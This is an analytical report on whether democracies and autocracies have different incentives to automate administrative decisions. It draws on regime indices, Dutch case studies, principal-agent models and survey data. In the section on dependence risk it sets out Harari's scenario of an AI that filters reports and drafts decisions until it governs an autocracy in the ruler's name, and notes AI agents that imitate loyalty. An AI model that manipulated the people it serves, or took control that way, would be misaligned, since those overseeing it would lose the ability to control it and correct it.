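# Do democracies and autocracies have different incentives to hand administrative decisions to AI?

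## The question and the terms it needs

Governments make millions of decisions about particular people, such as whether a student gets a grant, how much a speeding driver pays, or whether a family qualifies for cash support. Administrative authority is the legal power to make binding decisions of this kind. Since the 1960s, governments have let software do more and more of this work, a practice called automated decision-making. Some of the software applies fixed rules that a programmer wrote, and some has learned its rules from data. The newest kind, agentic AI, carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step.

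Two governments can automate the same decision for different reasons, even if they buy identical software. The Netherlands computerized its student grants over decades, as the scheme widened and the number of applicants grew. Suppose a ruler who faces no elections automates the same kind of grants. The number of applicants may matter there too, but the ruler may be more concerned that provincial officials sell grants or steer them to relatives without anyone in the capital finding out.

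The Dutch case in that contrast happened, but the other is hypothetical. Do authoritarian and democratic governments have different reasons to hand administrative decisions to software? If they do, does the difference change how people lose control over the state?

### Regime type, and how to measure it

Regime type means how far voters choose their government in free elections, and how far courts, parliaments and the press limit that government. It is a scale, with democracies at one end and autocracies at the other. Three organisations publish well-known ratings of regime type.

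V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, collects the judgements of thousands of scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by V-Dem's main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines an index of elections and the freedoms they need, such as free speech and free parties, with a second index called the "liberal component". This second index covers the rule of law, civil liberties and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive. A separate scheme sorts countries into four classes, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy.

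Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators. According to *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), political rights make up 40 of the possible 100 points and civil liberties 60, but the two totals count equally towards a country's status as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The ratings measure the freedoms people have in practice, so insurgent groups as well as governments can lower a country's score.

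The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the forecasting arm of The Economist Group, scores 167 countries and territories out of ten in its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026). The score is based on elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The EIU classes countries that score 4 or less as "authoritarian" and those above 8 as "full democracies", with "hybrid regimes" and "flawed democracies" in between.

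For the seven countries that matter most to the comparison, the V-Dem scores for 2025 and the current ratings in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* are these:

| Country | V-Dem: liberal democracy | V-Dem: elections | V-Dem: liberal component | V-Dem: class | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.96 | Liberal democracy | 94, Free |
| Germany | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.97 | Liberal democracy | 95, Free |
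| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 | Electoral democracy | 81, Free |
| Jordan | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.76 | Closed autocracy | 34, Partly Free |
| Kazakhstan | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.33 | Electoral autocracy | 23, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| China | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |

The two organisations rank the countries in almost the same order but disagree over labels, especially Jordan's. Freedom House calls Jordan Partly Free. V-Dem's scheme puts it in the lowest class, below Kazakhstan, although its score is twice Kazakhstan's, because that class is for countries without multiparty elections for the executive. Jordan has a ruling king, while Kazakhstan holds presidential elections that are neither free nor fair. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) scores Jordan (3.28), Kazakhstan (3.08) and the Emirates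 (3.07) similarly and classes all three as authoritarian.

V-Dem's component scores are more useful here than any of the labels. Jordan and Kazakhstan score about equally badly on elections, but Jordan scores 0.76 on the liberal component and Kazakhstan 0.33. Jordan's score even matches that of the United States, which is hard to take at face value, and both figures have considerable uncertainty (a standard deviation of about 0.06). Still, a country can have some legal limits on its government with little electoral democracy, or the reverse. If judges make governments careful about automation, a monarchy like Jordan's might also have reason to be careful.

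For the United States, by contrast, the three organisations agree that the rating fell but disagree on how far. Nord and colleagues report a fall from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, the largest in the country's history. They no longer class it as a liberal democracy, though they mark it as close enough to the line that it might still be one. Freedom House took off 3 points out of 100. The EIU took off 0.2 out of 10 and credits the courts with keeping the loss that small. This left the country with a score of 7.65 and the label "flawed democracy", according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. On a common 100-point scale, the three losses are 18, 3 and 2 points.

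Part of this comes from what each index counts. V-Dem's experts found the conduct of American elections unchanged in 2025. They recorded damage mostly to media freedom and to Congress's control of the executive, with some loss of judicial independence. The press, Congress and the courts would normally question a federal agency that hands decisions to software, so the United States is a poor example of "democracy" unless one also gives the year. The ratings can support an argument that depends on the gap between Germany and China, but not one that depends on the gap between Kazakhstan and the Emirates.

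### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving another party, human or machine, the power to decide on one's behalf. With software it comes in degrees:

- The software informs an official, for instance by fetching a file or working out an income.
- It recommends a decision, which an official accepts or rejects.
- It decides, unless somebody objects and a person overrules it.
- It decides alone, and in practice nobody can change the result.

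The administration of Dutch student grants moved up most of this ladder in about twenty years, as Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. At the start, officials had enormous discretion. They often knew the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for university.

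In the mid-1960s, the first computers stored records and printed the officials' decisions. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed the decisions, and officials remained formally responsible but in practice pressed a button to accept. Then a 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that the officials were no longer needed. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person looked at the case only if the student lodged an objection.

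Human oversight means the practical ability of a person to understand, correct, stop or reverse an automated decision. The grants officers of the early 1980s had this ability formally, but may have had less of it in practice. A system can therefore have one degree of automation in law and a higher one in practice, and most real disputes about automated government involve this difference.

Speeding fines, the other Dutch case in the article, come closer to the top of the ladder. After a reform in 1990, cameras photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers turned the data into a fine. A driver could still appeal to the public prosecutor, who was the first person to consider the case. But the new law limited what an appeal could achieve. Under the old system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing, and the new law did not allow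 this.

None of this involved what people now call AI. König and Wenzelburger (2026), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, distinguish older expert systems, whose rules people program in advance, from machine learning, which derives its decision rules from data. Both Dutch systems were of the older kind. How much software decides doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is. A few lines of arithmetic can fine a hundred thousand drivers, while a sophisticated model may only give a judge a number to consider. Machine learning does make oversight harder in one respect, because a particular result can be difficult to explain even afterwards.

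### Where the discretion goes

Bovens and Zouridis argue that officials' discretion moves rather than disappears when software replaces them. Their account has three stages.

They begin with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats: welfare workers, police officers and others who deal with citizens directly and have real freedom in how they treat them. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through fixed forms and digital decision trees that leave little to their judgement. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases. The remaining staff design and maintain the systems, manage the process, or answer questions and complaints.

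Somebody still has to turn the law into code, and laws are full of vague terms, such as which income counts or what a travel expense is. The designers and legal staff who interpret these terms are making policy, much as the old officials did. Their decisions reach further, because a programmer's reading of a clause applies to every student in the country, while a harsh grants officer affected only the students whose cases that officer handled. The designers of the grants system, for example, built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court rejected. This is reassuring about the Netherlands, but such a correction requires a court that will hear the case and an agency that will obey the ruling.

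Bovens and Zouridis see a benefit in the change. They think software leaves hardly any room for an official's personal bias, such as a bias based on seeing who came by car. But they worry that the controls on government, such as sign-off by superiors and case-by-case review by courts, were developed for officials and hardly apply to the people who design the software.

They also list what pushes an agency toward automation: laws with an if/then structure, large numbers of similar cases, centralised organisation, an alliance of lawyers and system designers backed by efficiency-minded managers, and a legal culture that prizes certainty and formal equality. Free elections are not on the list. That legal culture might be more common where courts are strong, but a centralised autocracy with detailed regulations could meet most of the other conditions. The account explains how automation proceeds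 once an agency wants it, but it explains much less about why a government would want it, which is where regime type might matter.

Bovens and Zouridis draw on only two Dutch agencies, and they limit their claim to large offices that process cases under detailed law, leaving aside teaching, nursing and policing. Still, the general direction they describe seems right. *Digital Discretion*, a later review of the research, concludes that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. It suggests that this change can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service while weakening professional and relational ones. That fits the experience of the Dutch students, who escaped the official who disapproved of cars but also lost the one who telephoned.

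### Who can lose control

"Losing control of the state" can mean a loss of control by any of at least three groups. Citizens have control when they can understand a decision, contest it and, in a democracy, vote out the people responsible. Front-line officials have it when they can bend a rule or refuse to apply it. Leaders, whether a ruler or an elected government, have it when the state carries out their decisions.

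Giving one group more control can leave another with less. The Dutch ministry gained more control over how the country spent the money by taking discretion away from its grants officers. Citizens can gain or lose when software replaces a clerk who has discretion, because the clerk might have demanded a bribe or might have quietly overlooked a missing document for a family that would otherwise go hungry. Where courts work and the press is free, citizens have other ways to get a bad decision changed, but elsewhere a sympathetic clerk may have been their only one.

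Leaders at the top do not always gain power either. A government that takes power from ten thousand clerks keeps it only if it can check what the designers, or the company that sold the system, have built. Otherwise, control passes to a much smaller group that may be harder to watch. The claims that AI strengthens a regime and that it weakens human control can therefore both be true of the same system, because they are about different people. "Gradual disempowerment" means the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces people in many small steps, and the fear is that all three parties eventually lose power.

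### The choice of cases

This report compares cases from welfare, courts, credit, and government-wide AI agents. It uses these cases because they are well documented and together cover almost the whole range from democracy to autocracy. Much of the credit sector is private, so credit matters here mainly where the state sets the rules or uses the scores.

The cases are not a random sample, so they can show how a government came to delegate a decision and what happened next, but not how often autocracies or democracies do it. Autocracies also publish less. When software harms people in Australia or Germany, a court or newspaper will probably record it. In China or the Emirates, much more of the record consists of what the government chose to announce. The cases therefore probably overrepresent failures in democracies and launches in autocracies, and the lack of a known scandal in an autocracy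 is weak evidence that its system works.

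## Why autocrats and elected governments might delegate for different reasons

The imaginary ruler whose provincial officials sell student grants has what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal (the ruler) gives a task to an agent (the officials) who knows more about the situation and may want something different. The resulting harm to the principal, through corruption, shirking or disloyalty, is called agency loss. Elected governments suffer from agency loss too, but autocrats have extra reasons to worry about it.

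### Loyal officials or competent ones

Dictators need good information and capable staff to stay in power, yet they usually end up badly informed and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates (Egorov and Sonin, *Authoritarian Institutions*, 2024). "Dictators and Their Viziers", an earlier paper by the same two economists, models how this happens. A capable deputy is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed, and so knows when to join one. A ruler who feels insecure therefore picks a less capable deputy and accepts worse government. In his Moscow Times column *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called this a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

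Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model in which the danger comes from the deputy, who may stage a coup. A more capable ruler can therefore safely appoint a more capable deputy. Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule. Stalin had Molotov, who was useful but less able than Trotsky. Atatürk was competent enough to rely on the very able İsmet İnönü, a partnership of a kind Gehlbach considers rare.

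Software seems to offer autocrats a way out of the choice between competent and loyal officials, since making a program better at assessing grants doesn't make it more likely to stage a coup. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists help with loyalty problems as one of three advantages that AI gives autocrats, along with cheaper surveillance and effectiveness against challenges from outside the regime.

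It's less clear how much of this applies to decisions about grants and fines. The models are about a ruler's closest deputies, and a provincial clerk can't stage a coup. Clerks can take bribes, favour relatives or ignore instructions, but they can do that in democracies too. The incentive may also vary among autocracies. Egorov and Sonin think an institutionalised ruling party makes the loyalty problem less severe, so a personal dictator may have more to gain from AI than the Chinese Communist Party does.

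Software does not always prevent officials from acting in their own interest. During the pandemic, China's Health Code system gave people a green, yellow or red status that decided whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) treats the case as a blow to the system's legitimacy. It was also a familiar agency problem, in which officials use delegated power for their own ends, but here the software let them restrict people's movement remotely.

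### Depending on a system nobody can check

A ruler who replaces officials with software has a new agent to worry about. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) extends the principal-agent framework to AI systems in public administration because those in charge still can't observe the agent directly and must judge its performance from results. Dependence risk is the danger that whoever delegates loses the ability to govern without the system or to check what it does.

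The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known version of this argument, though he first became known for nearly the opposite view. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) warned that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. More recently, Harari has said that algorithms could take over an autocracy much more easily than a democracy. On this view, the only remaining obstacle is that the people at the top don't yet trust the algorithm enough. According to the study guide SuperSummary, his book *Nexus* calls dictators probably the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI.

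Where one person decides everything, whoever controls the information that reaches that person has a great deal of power, and subordinates have sometimes used it to isolate a ruler and govern in his name. An AI system that filters the reports, ranks the threats and drafts the decisions would be in the same position. In a democracy, it would also have to get past courts, a legislature, opposition parties and newspapers with their own sources. Harari's two arguments are compatible, since the first concerns the regime's hold on its citizens and the second concerns the ruler's hold on the regime.

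Harari's scenario requires a very capable AI, and the Dutch computers that issued speeding fines could not have manipulated anyone. But a milder form of dependence can develop without manipulation. Once a ministry's experienced grants officers have retired, it may have nobody left who would notice that the system's results are wrong.

Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, adds in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autocrats' usual tools don't work on autonomous AI agents. A state can't imprison such an agent or frighten it into a confession, and a system that imitates loyalty to the Party has none in the human sense. Veitch concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. This conclusion seems hasty, because a ruler only needs a machine to do reliably what its designers intended, and training can shape behaviour without threats or human loyalty.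 The hard part is checking that the training has worked and that the designers intended what the ruler wanted.

Rulers may also anticipate the danger. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required platforms whose recommendation systems can sway public opinion to file details and self-assessments in a national registry, and to update the filings when the systems change. The requirement shows that the government recognizes it needs to know what the algorithms do, though self-reporting by companies is a modest safeguard.

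### Distorted data

Suppose the ruler trusts the system and the system works as designed. It still needs accurate information, and repression makes accurate information scarce.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) made this case in the essay *Spirals of Delusion*. Farrell later summarised it in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), a reply to Harari's 2018 claim that machine learning would turn the centralisation of information from a handicap into an advantage. Officials whose careers depend on a figure will manipulate it, and software that learns from the figure will learn the manipulated version. Machine learning can also reinforce its own mistakes, for instance when police patrol wherever past patrols made arrests. Democracies have this problem too, but critics there can point it out. Farrell calls the original essay's arguments "plausibility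 claims" rather than findings.

The political scientist Eddie Yang then tested a related idea, the "authoritarian data problem", in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so the data contain few examples of what the regime most wants to detect. As Farrell recounts the study, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media service, and scored them with a political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese company. The AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) presents this as a basic limit on AI as a tool of control. Adding more of the same data barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the censors didn't control and where users wrote more freely, helped a good deal.

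Users also change their language on purpose. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) describes a stream of new homophones, puns and euphemisms that the algorithms have to learn from scratch.

Yang's evidence is about censorship, but self-censorship probably matters little in a student grants system. The system needs to know family income, which people have reasons to understate under any kind of government. Manipulated figures are a bigger problem, because a governor who has promised to end poverty may not want the poor to appear in the data. Software can reduce this problem if it takes its data directly from tax records or electricity meters, which leaves the governor's office with fewer figures to alter.

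### Punishing the innocent or missing opponents

Even with honest data, a system that predicts who is dangerous will make mistakes, and somebody has to choose which kind to accept more of. Lowering the threshold for calling a person "risky" catches more opponents but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

One example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99 per cent accuracy. If it is equally accurate for threats and for everyone else, it will catch about ten threats and wrongly flag about ten thousand innocent people, so only one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. If the regime raises the threshold until the system flags one innocent person in a thousand but catches only six of the ten threats, the list will still include about a thousand innocent people and miss four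 threats.

Checking each alert by hand would help, but the alerts would pile up and the regime would lose the speed it bought the system for. Citizens also adapt to whatever signals the system uses. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments in this position swing between the two errors, tightening at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening. Their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. Nationwide protests broke out in November 2022, and on December 7 the government announced its most sweeping easing since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some protesters. The example fits only loosely, because the protesters were angry about lockdowns as a whole, and a better-calibrated Health Code might not have placated them.

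Anastasopoulos and Lian are surely right that better AI can't eliminate the trade-off, but it can reduce both errors at once. A regime may be content with an imperfect system that is much better than its informers.

The same error rate also causes much less trouble in ordinary administration, where the thing to detect is common. Suppose a million people apply for a benefit, 300,000 of them qualify, and the system is again 99 per cent accurate. It wrongly refuses 3,000 people and wrongly pays 7,000, and about 98 per cent of those it approves do qualify. The refusals may be disastrous for the families, but there are too few to overwhelm the agency. The dilemma therefore gives an autocrat a strong reason to be careful with automated policing of dissent, but a much weaker one with automated welfare.

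### People still have to enforce

A decision made by AI changes little until somebody carries it out. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats can see more than before but still rely on people for coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

After the protests that began in Iran in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026, and the regime used live ammunition and foreign militias to survive, in violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people. To suppress the protests, the regime still needed men who were willing to shoot. China also still depends on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, as Carrozza,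 Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*.

Autocrats now need people to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse, which limits how far an autocrat can go. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Truex quotes a writer who fears that powerful AI could remove this limit. That would require machines that can coerce people as well as watch them.

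Many administrative decisions already need no one to enforce them, though. If software rejects a grant application, the money doesn't arrive, and if it deducts a fine from a bank account, no police officer has to agree. An autocrat can therefore fully automate benefits and fines more easily than arrests.

### What elected governments want and what holds them back

Elected governments automate to handle large numbers of cases quickly and cheaply, as with the Dutch student grants. Ministers may also want to curb their officials' discretion, but unlike autocrats, they seldom need to fear a coup by those officials.

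Accountability holds elected governments back from delegating to AI, because part of the harm from wrong decisions comes back to those who chose the system. A court can order repayment, a newspaper can find the family that lost its home, and voters can remember what happened. This is unpleasant for ministers, but the complaints help the government see where the system is going wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian make the same point about democracy in general, where protest and open argument look messy but reveal mistakes and create ways to correct them.

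Elected governments don't face equal political pressure from everyone their mistakes harm. If a hundred thousand homeowners get wrong tax bills, the story will reach the front pages within days. People who are poor, foreign or in prison have less access to lawyers and fewer votes, so a mistake that harms only them may go on for years.

Automation can also make blame harder to assign. Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez find that AI systems can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable, according to *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* in Tech Policy Press. Their study looks for these practices in any country, not only in authoritarian states. Veitch notes that trade secrecy often shields the companies that supply governments from public review. A minister who can blame the software and a supplier who doesn't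 have to explain it both have less to fear from an error than a minister whose own officials made it.

### A simple model

A small formula can put these incentives side by side. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose a government hands a type of case to a machine when

c_h + a > c_m + eHk + d

The left side adds officials' pay and offices for each case (c_h) to the agency loss from leaving the case to them (a). The right side covers giving the case to the machine, and consists of the running cost per case (c_m), the accountability cost (eHk) and the dependence risk (d). In the accountability cost, e is the machine's extra error rate compared with officials, H is the harm per error, and k is the share of that harm that returns to the decision-maker. All of these are values as the decision-maker sees them, which may differ from the true ones.

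Suppose officials cost 40 euros a case and the machine costs 5, but the machine's extra errors do an average of 100 euros of harm per case (eH = 100). For example, it might make five more errors in every hundred cases, each doing 2,000 euros of harm.

| Who decides, and about whom | a | k | Officials | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government, people with political influence | 10 | 0.6 | 50 | 65 | Keep the officials |
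| Elected government, people with little political weight | 10 | 0.2 | 50 | 25 | Delegate |
| Autocrat, ordinary cases | 30 | 0.1 | 70 | 15 + d | Delegate unless d exceeds 55 |

In the table, d is zero for the elected government. The first two rows have the same budget, software and harm, and differ only in k. The elected government switches to the machine once k falls below 0.45. A government that bore all the harm itself (k = 1) would face a cost of 105 and would keep its officials in every row. So where the table shows "delegate", the government benefits from delegating only because somebody else bears most of the harm.

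Distorted data may do little to deter an autocrat. If bad data double the harm from errors to 200 euros a case, the formula puts the cost of the autocrat's machine at 25 + d instead of 15 + d, which is still far below 70. The same doubling would raise the elected government's cost in the first row from 65 to 125. So even if Farrell and colleagues are right that autocracies get worse results from AI, those results may not give autocrats much reason to hold back.

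Errors matter more if they can hurt the ruler. Suppose a wrong decision might set off a protest or free a rival, so that k rises to 0.7. Using the machine then brings a loss of 75, even before counting any dependence risk, so the autocrat keeps the officials.

Some of the simplifications make the machine look better than it should. The formula assumes that software removes the whole agency loss, which did not happen in Henan. If two-thirds of the autocrat's loss remains because local officials can still alter the results, the total loss with the machine is 35 + d, and a dependence risk (d) above 35 is enough to stop the autocrat from delegating. Setting d at zero for the elected government also favours the machine, since ministries can become dependent on a supplier too, although a minister who expects to leave office in three years may still treat that risk as zero.

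### Five predictions

These arguments, with the formula as a rough guide, lead to five predictions.

1. Autocracies automate mainly to control their officials, and democracies mainly to save money. The numbers above support only a weaker version. Agency loss makes up 30 of the 65 euros that the autocrat gains by dropping the officials and 10 of the elected government's 45, so control matters about twice as much to the autocrat, but saving money still matters more. "Mainly" would need an agency loss above 35. Official statements are poor evidence here, because any government can say that it wants efficiency. A better sign is whether the software also monitors the officials who use it.

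2. Autocracies roll systems out faster and from the top. The accountability cost is lower, and fewer people can block the decision, since consolidated authoritarian regimes usually have fewer checks and balances, as Egorov and Sonin note. The counterargument is that officials who profit from the old system can stall the new one or feed it nonsense. An announcement from the capital is therefore weak evidence that the local office uses the software.

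3. Autocracies keep politically sensitive decisions in human hands. Errors there come back to the ruler, and so does the dependence. China's rules for AI-generated media and for generative AI services fit this, since they include human review of politically sensitive functions, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Automated censorship fits it badly. Few things are more sensitive in China, but there are far too many posts for people to read, and in the formula a very high c_h can outweigh everything else.

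4. Democracies correct errors more openly and more fully. This doesn't mean faster, because a court case can take years, while the Chinese government dropped most of its covid controls within weeks of the protests. But the same government suppressed public discussion of the protests. Full correction would mean that the government admits the error, repays the people it harmed and changes the system.

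5. Democracies delegate readily where the people at risk are politically weak or the executive faces few constraints. Both conditions lower k. An article in Lawfare adds that the effect can run the other way, because AI used in law enforcement can itself weaken the checks on the executive and concentrate power in fewer hands, including in American cities. Carrozza and colleagues doubt more generally that AI's effects follow regime type. They observe that governments in Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka want facial recognition and similar tools too, and suspect that what the buyers share is a wish for more control over their populations. If welfare claimants in a rich democracy turn out to get much the same treatment as those in an autocracy, k would explain more than elections do.

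## What cross-country data show

No cross-country dataset seems to record how many official decisions each government leaves to software, so nobody has tested the five predictions directly. Researchers have mainly compared countries on government websites, AI policies and public opinion, which are easier to observe.

### Digital government

Most of this research uses the United Nations E-Government Development Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1 on the scope and quality of their online services, their telecommunications infrastructure, and their human capital. If autocrats had little interest in digital administration, their countries should score poorly.

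Autocracies scored lower at first. *Political determinants of e-government performance revisited* (Stier, 2015) uses cross-sectional regressions, which compare countries at a single point in time, on all seven editions of the index then available. Democracy was originally the main political source of high scores, which Stier attributes to an environment that favours innovation. Autocracies then began to catch up, and a government's capacity to carry out its plans mattered more as the technology became more demanding.

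Stier thinks the autocracies wanted to encourage pro-regime activism online and to gain legitimacy through economic performance. Both are plausible, but a regression on website scores can't distinguish them from a wish to monitor provincial officials.

Later studies differ on whether democracies still lead. *E-government performance in democracies versus autocracies* (Bougherra, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) combined correlations from the UN index with expert interviews and concluded that democracies do better. But *Political Determinants of E-Government Development*, a conference paper by Stier, found no democratic advantage after sorting countries into two groups instead of placing them on a scale.

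The same data can produce both results. For example, an autocracy might have a democracy score of 2 out of ten, and two democracies might have scores of 6 and 9, with e-government scores of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.80 respectively. A line fitted through the three points slopes upward, so democracy seems to help. Yet the two democracies average 0.65, the same as the autocracy. The slope comes from the gap between the weak democracy and the strong one. Real countries also vary a lot within each group, as Kneuer and Harnisch found in *Diffusion of e-government and e-participation in democracies and autocracies* (2016).

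Some of the disagreement may also come from mismatched years. The UN reviews websites in the year before it publishes the index, and Stier complains that most authors overlook this. Some use political data from 2012 to explain websites from 2011.

The best statistical evidence that democracies and autocracies want different things comes from Cho and Rethemeyer's study of which governments learn from each other. They traced links among 148 countries between 2003 and 2014, through international organisations and through the e-government conferences that the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, hold for public managers. Links between countries with the same type of regime were associated with better e-participation, meaning online tools for consulting citizens. Links between autocracies were also associated with better online services. Links between a democracy and an autocracy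 were not associated with better e-participation, and were associated with worse online services. Cho and Rethemeyer conclude that democracies and autocracies have different ideas of what e-government is for.

That reading is reasonable, though the study has data only on the links, not on their purposes. Autocracies that learn from each other may also share a language, a region or oil income, which might help ideas spread between them.

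Autocracies have closed much of the gap with democracies in the UN's e-government rankings. In 2022, the Emirates came 13th and were the only clear autocracy in the top 15 (United Nations, *Denmark, Finland and South Korea top the 2022 UN e-government ranking*, 2022). Singapore came 12th, but regime indices disagree about how to class it. In 2024, the Emirates were 11th and Saudi Arabia, previously outside the top 15, was 6th (United Nations, *Denmark, Estonia and Singapore top the 2024 UN E-government ranking*, 2024). In the 2026 survey, Saudi Arabia is 4th and the Emirates 5th, ahead of Britain, Estonia and Finland (Xinhua, *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist*, 2026). Kazakhstan has joined the top rating class of 21 countries for the first time. China scores 0.8743 against a world average of 0.6675 (Shang Xuqian's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, 2026).

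These figures show that autocracies can be both interested in digital government and able to build it. They also fit the prediction of fast, top-down rollouts, but there may be a simpler explanation. The Gulf states are rich, and two of the index's three parts are based on the quality of networks and schooling.

### AI capacity

Fewer studies look at AI itself. In *The politics of AI*, Filgueiras (2022) compared 30 developing countries using fuzzy-set analysis, which assigns each country a degree of membership from 0 to 1 in sets such as "authoritarian" and then identifies the combinations of conditions that go with a given result. Authoritarian countries did better at developing AI. But AI development includes industry and markets, so a country could do well by supporting its technology companies even if its welfare offices still used paper.

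The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) of the consultancy Oxford Insights covers 195 countries with 69 indicators. The United States ranks 1st and China 8th, up from 23rd the year before. That jump is hard to interpret because the previous edition measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the 2025 edition measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher than 8th, since outsiders have little access to data on what China has deployed.

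Part of any correlation between this index and democracy would also be built in, because the index gives governments points for protecting people's rights while they adopt AI, and democracy indices give points for much the same thing. A country that automated every benefit decision and abolished appeals might score well for adoption and badly for governance, and so end up with an unremarkable total.

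### What citizens think of AI

In the formula for delegation, errors harm a government less when citizens object less. Surveys give some idea of whether people in autocracies object less to AI.

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares countries' scores on the EIU's ten-point democracy index with their average answers to an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, people in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI, considered it less trustworthy, and were less willing to rely on it.

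The table shows how much a country's average answer changes with each one-point increase in democracy. "Background" means age, sex, education and national income. "AI literacy" covers knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and training. "n.s." marks results that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | No controls | Background | AI literacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 (n.s.) | −0.046 |
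| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust | −0.179 | −0.093 (n.s.) | −0.051 | −0.044 (n.s.) |

With no controls, the model predicts average acceptance of about 3.7 in a country that scores 3 for democracy, a little below Jordan, and about 3.0 in a country that scores 8. Kiss and Rosa-García describe the scales as running from 1 to 7, but the acceptance question appears to have only five possible answers, from "not at all" to "completely". If so, 3.0 is "moderate" acceptance and 3.7 is most of the way from there to "high".

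With all the controls, the gap shrinks from 0.67 to 0.23. A gap of 0.23 is equivalent to 23 out of every hundred people in the more democratic country answering one step less favourably, and the rest answering the same as people in the less democratic one. That difference is real, but small compared with the difference made by having courts that can stop a welfare system.

The result for trust is no longer statistically significant, but the effect may remain. The estimate for trust (−0.044) is almost the same as the one for acceptance (−0.046) but less precise, with a standard error of 0.032 instead of 0.018. The estimates are generally imprecise because the regressions have only 47 data points, one per country, however many people answered the survey. The fullest version uses 11 predictors.

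It's also debatable whether to control for AI literacy. If an autocratic government promotes AI and trains its citizens to use it, and they come to like it, then literacy is one of the ways the regime affects opinion, and controlling for it leaves out part of the effect. If literacy has nothing to do with the regime, the smaller figure, which controls for literacy, is the better one.

The pattern survives several checks. Leaving out China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt, which stand apart at the autocratic end, makes the fully controlled figure for acceptance more negative (−0.068). So the pattern doesn't depend on those four countries, but without them the comparison is mostly among democracies and hybrid regimes. A survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries by Pham and colleagues, as summarised by Kiss and Rosa-García, only partly supports the pattern. People in flawed democracies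 had a more positive attitude to AI than people in full democracies, but the two groups trusted "AI solutions" equally.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions get used to them and stop asking for explanations, or that they learn to defer to authority. The survey can't distinguish these explanations from a less political one, that people in fast-growing economies have seen technology improve their lives and expect it to keep doing so. People in emerging economies do accept AI more, and controlling for the democracy score reduces that difference by 35 to 40 per cent.

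### Does AI change the regime?

Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) argue in *Why does AI hinder democratization?* that technology affects regime type, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that regime type shapes attitudes or policies. They find that over about ten years, advances in AI and in information and communication technology held back democracy in many countries.

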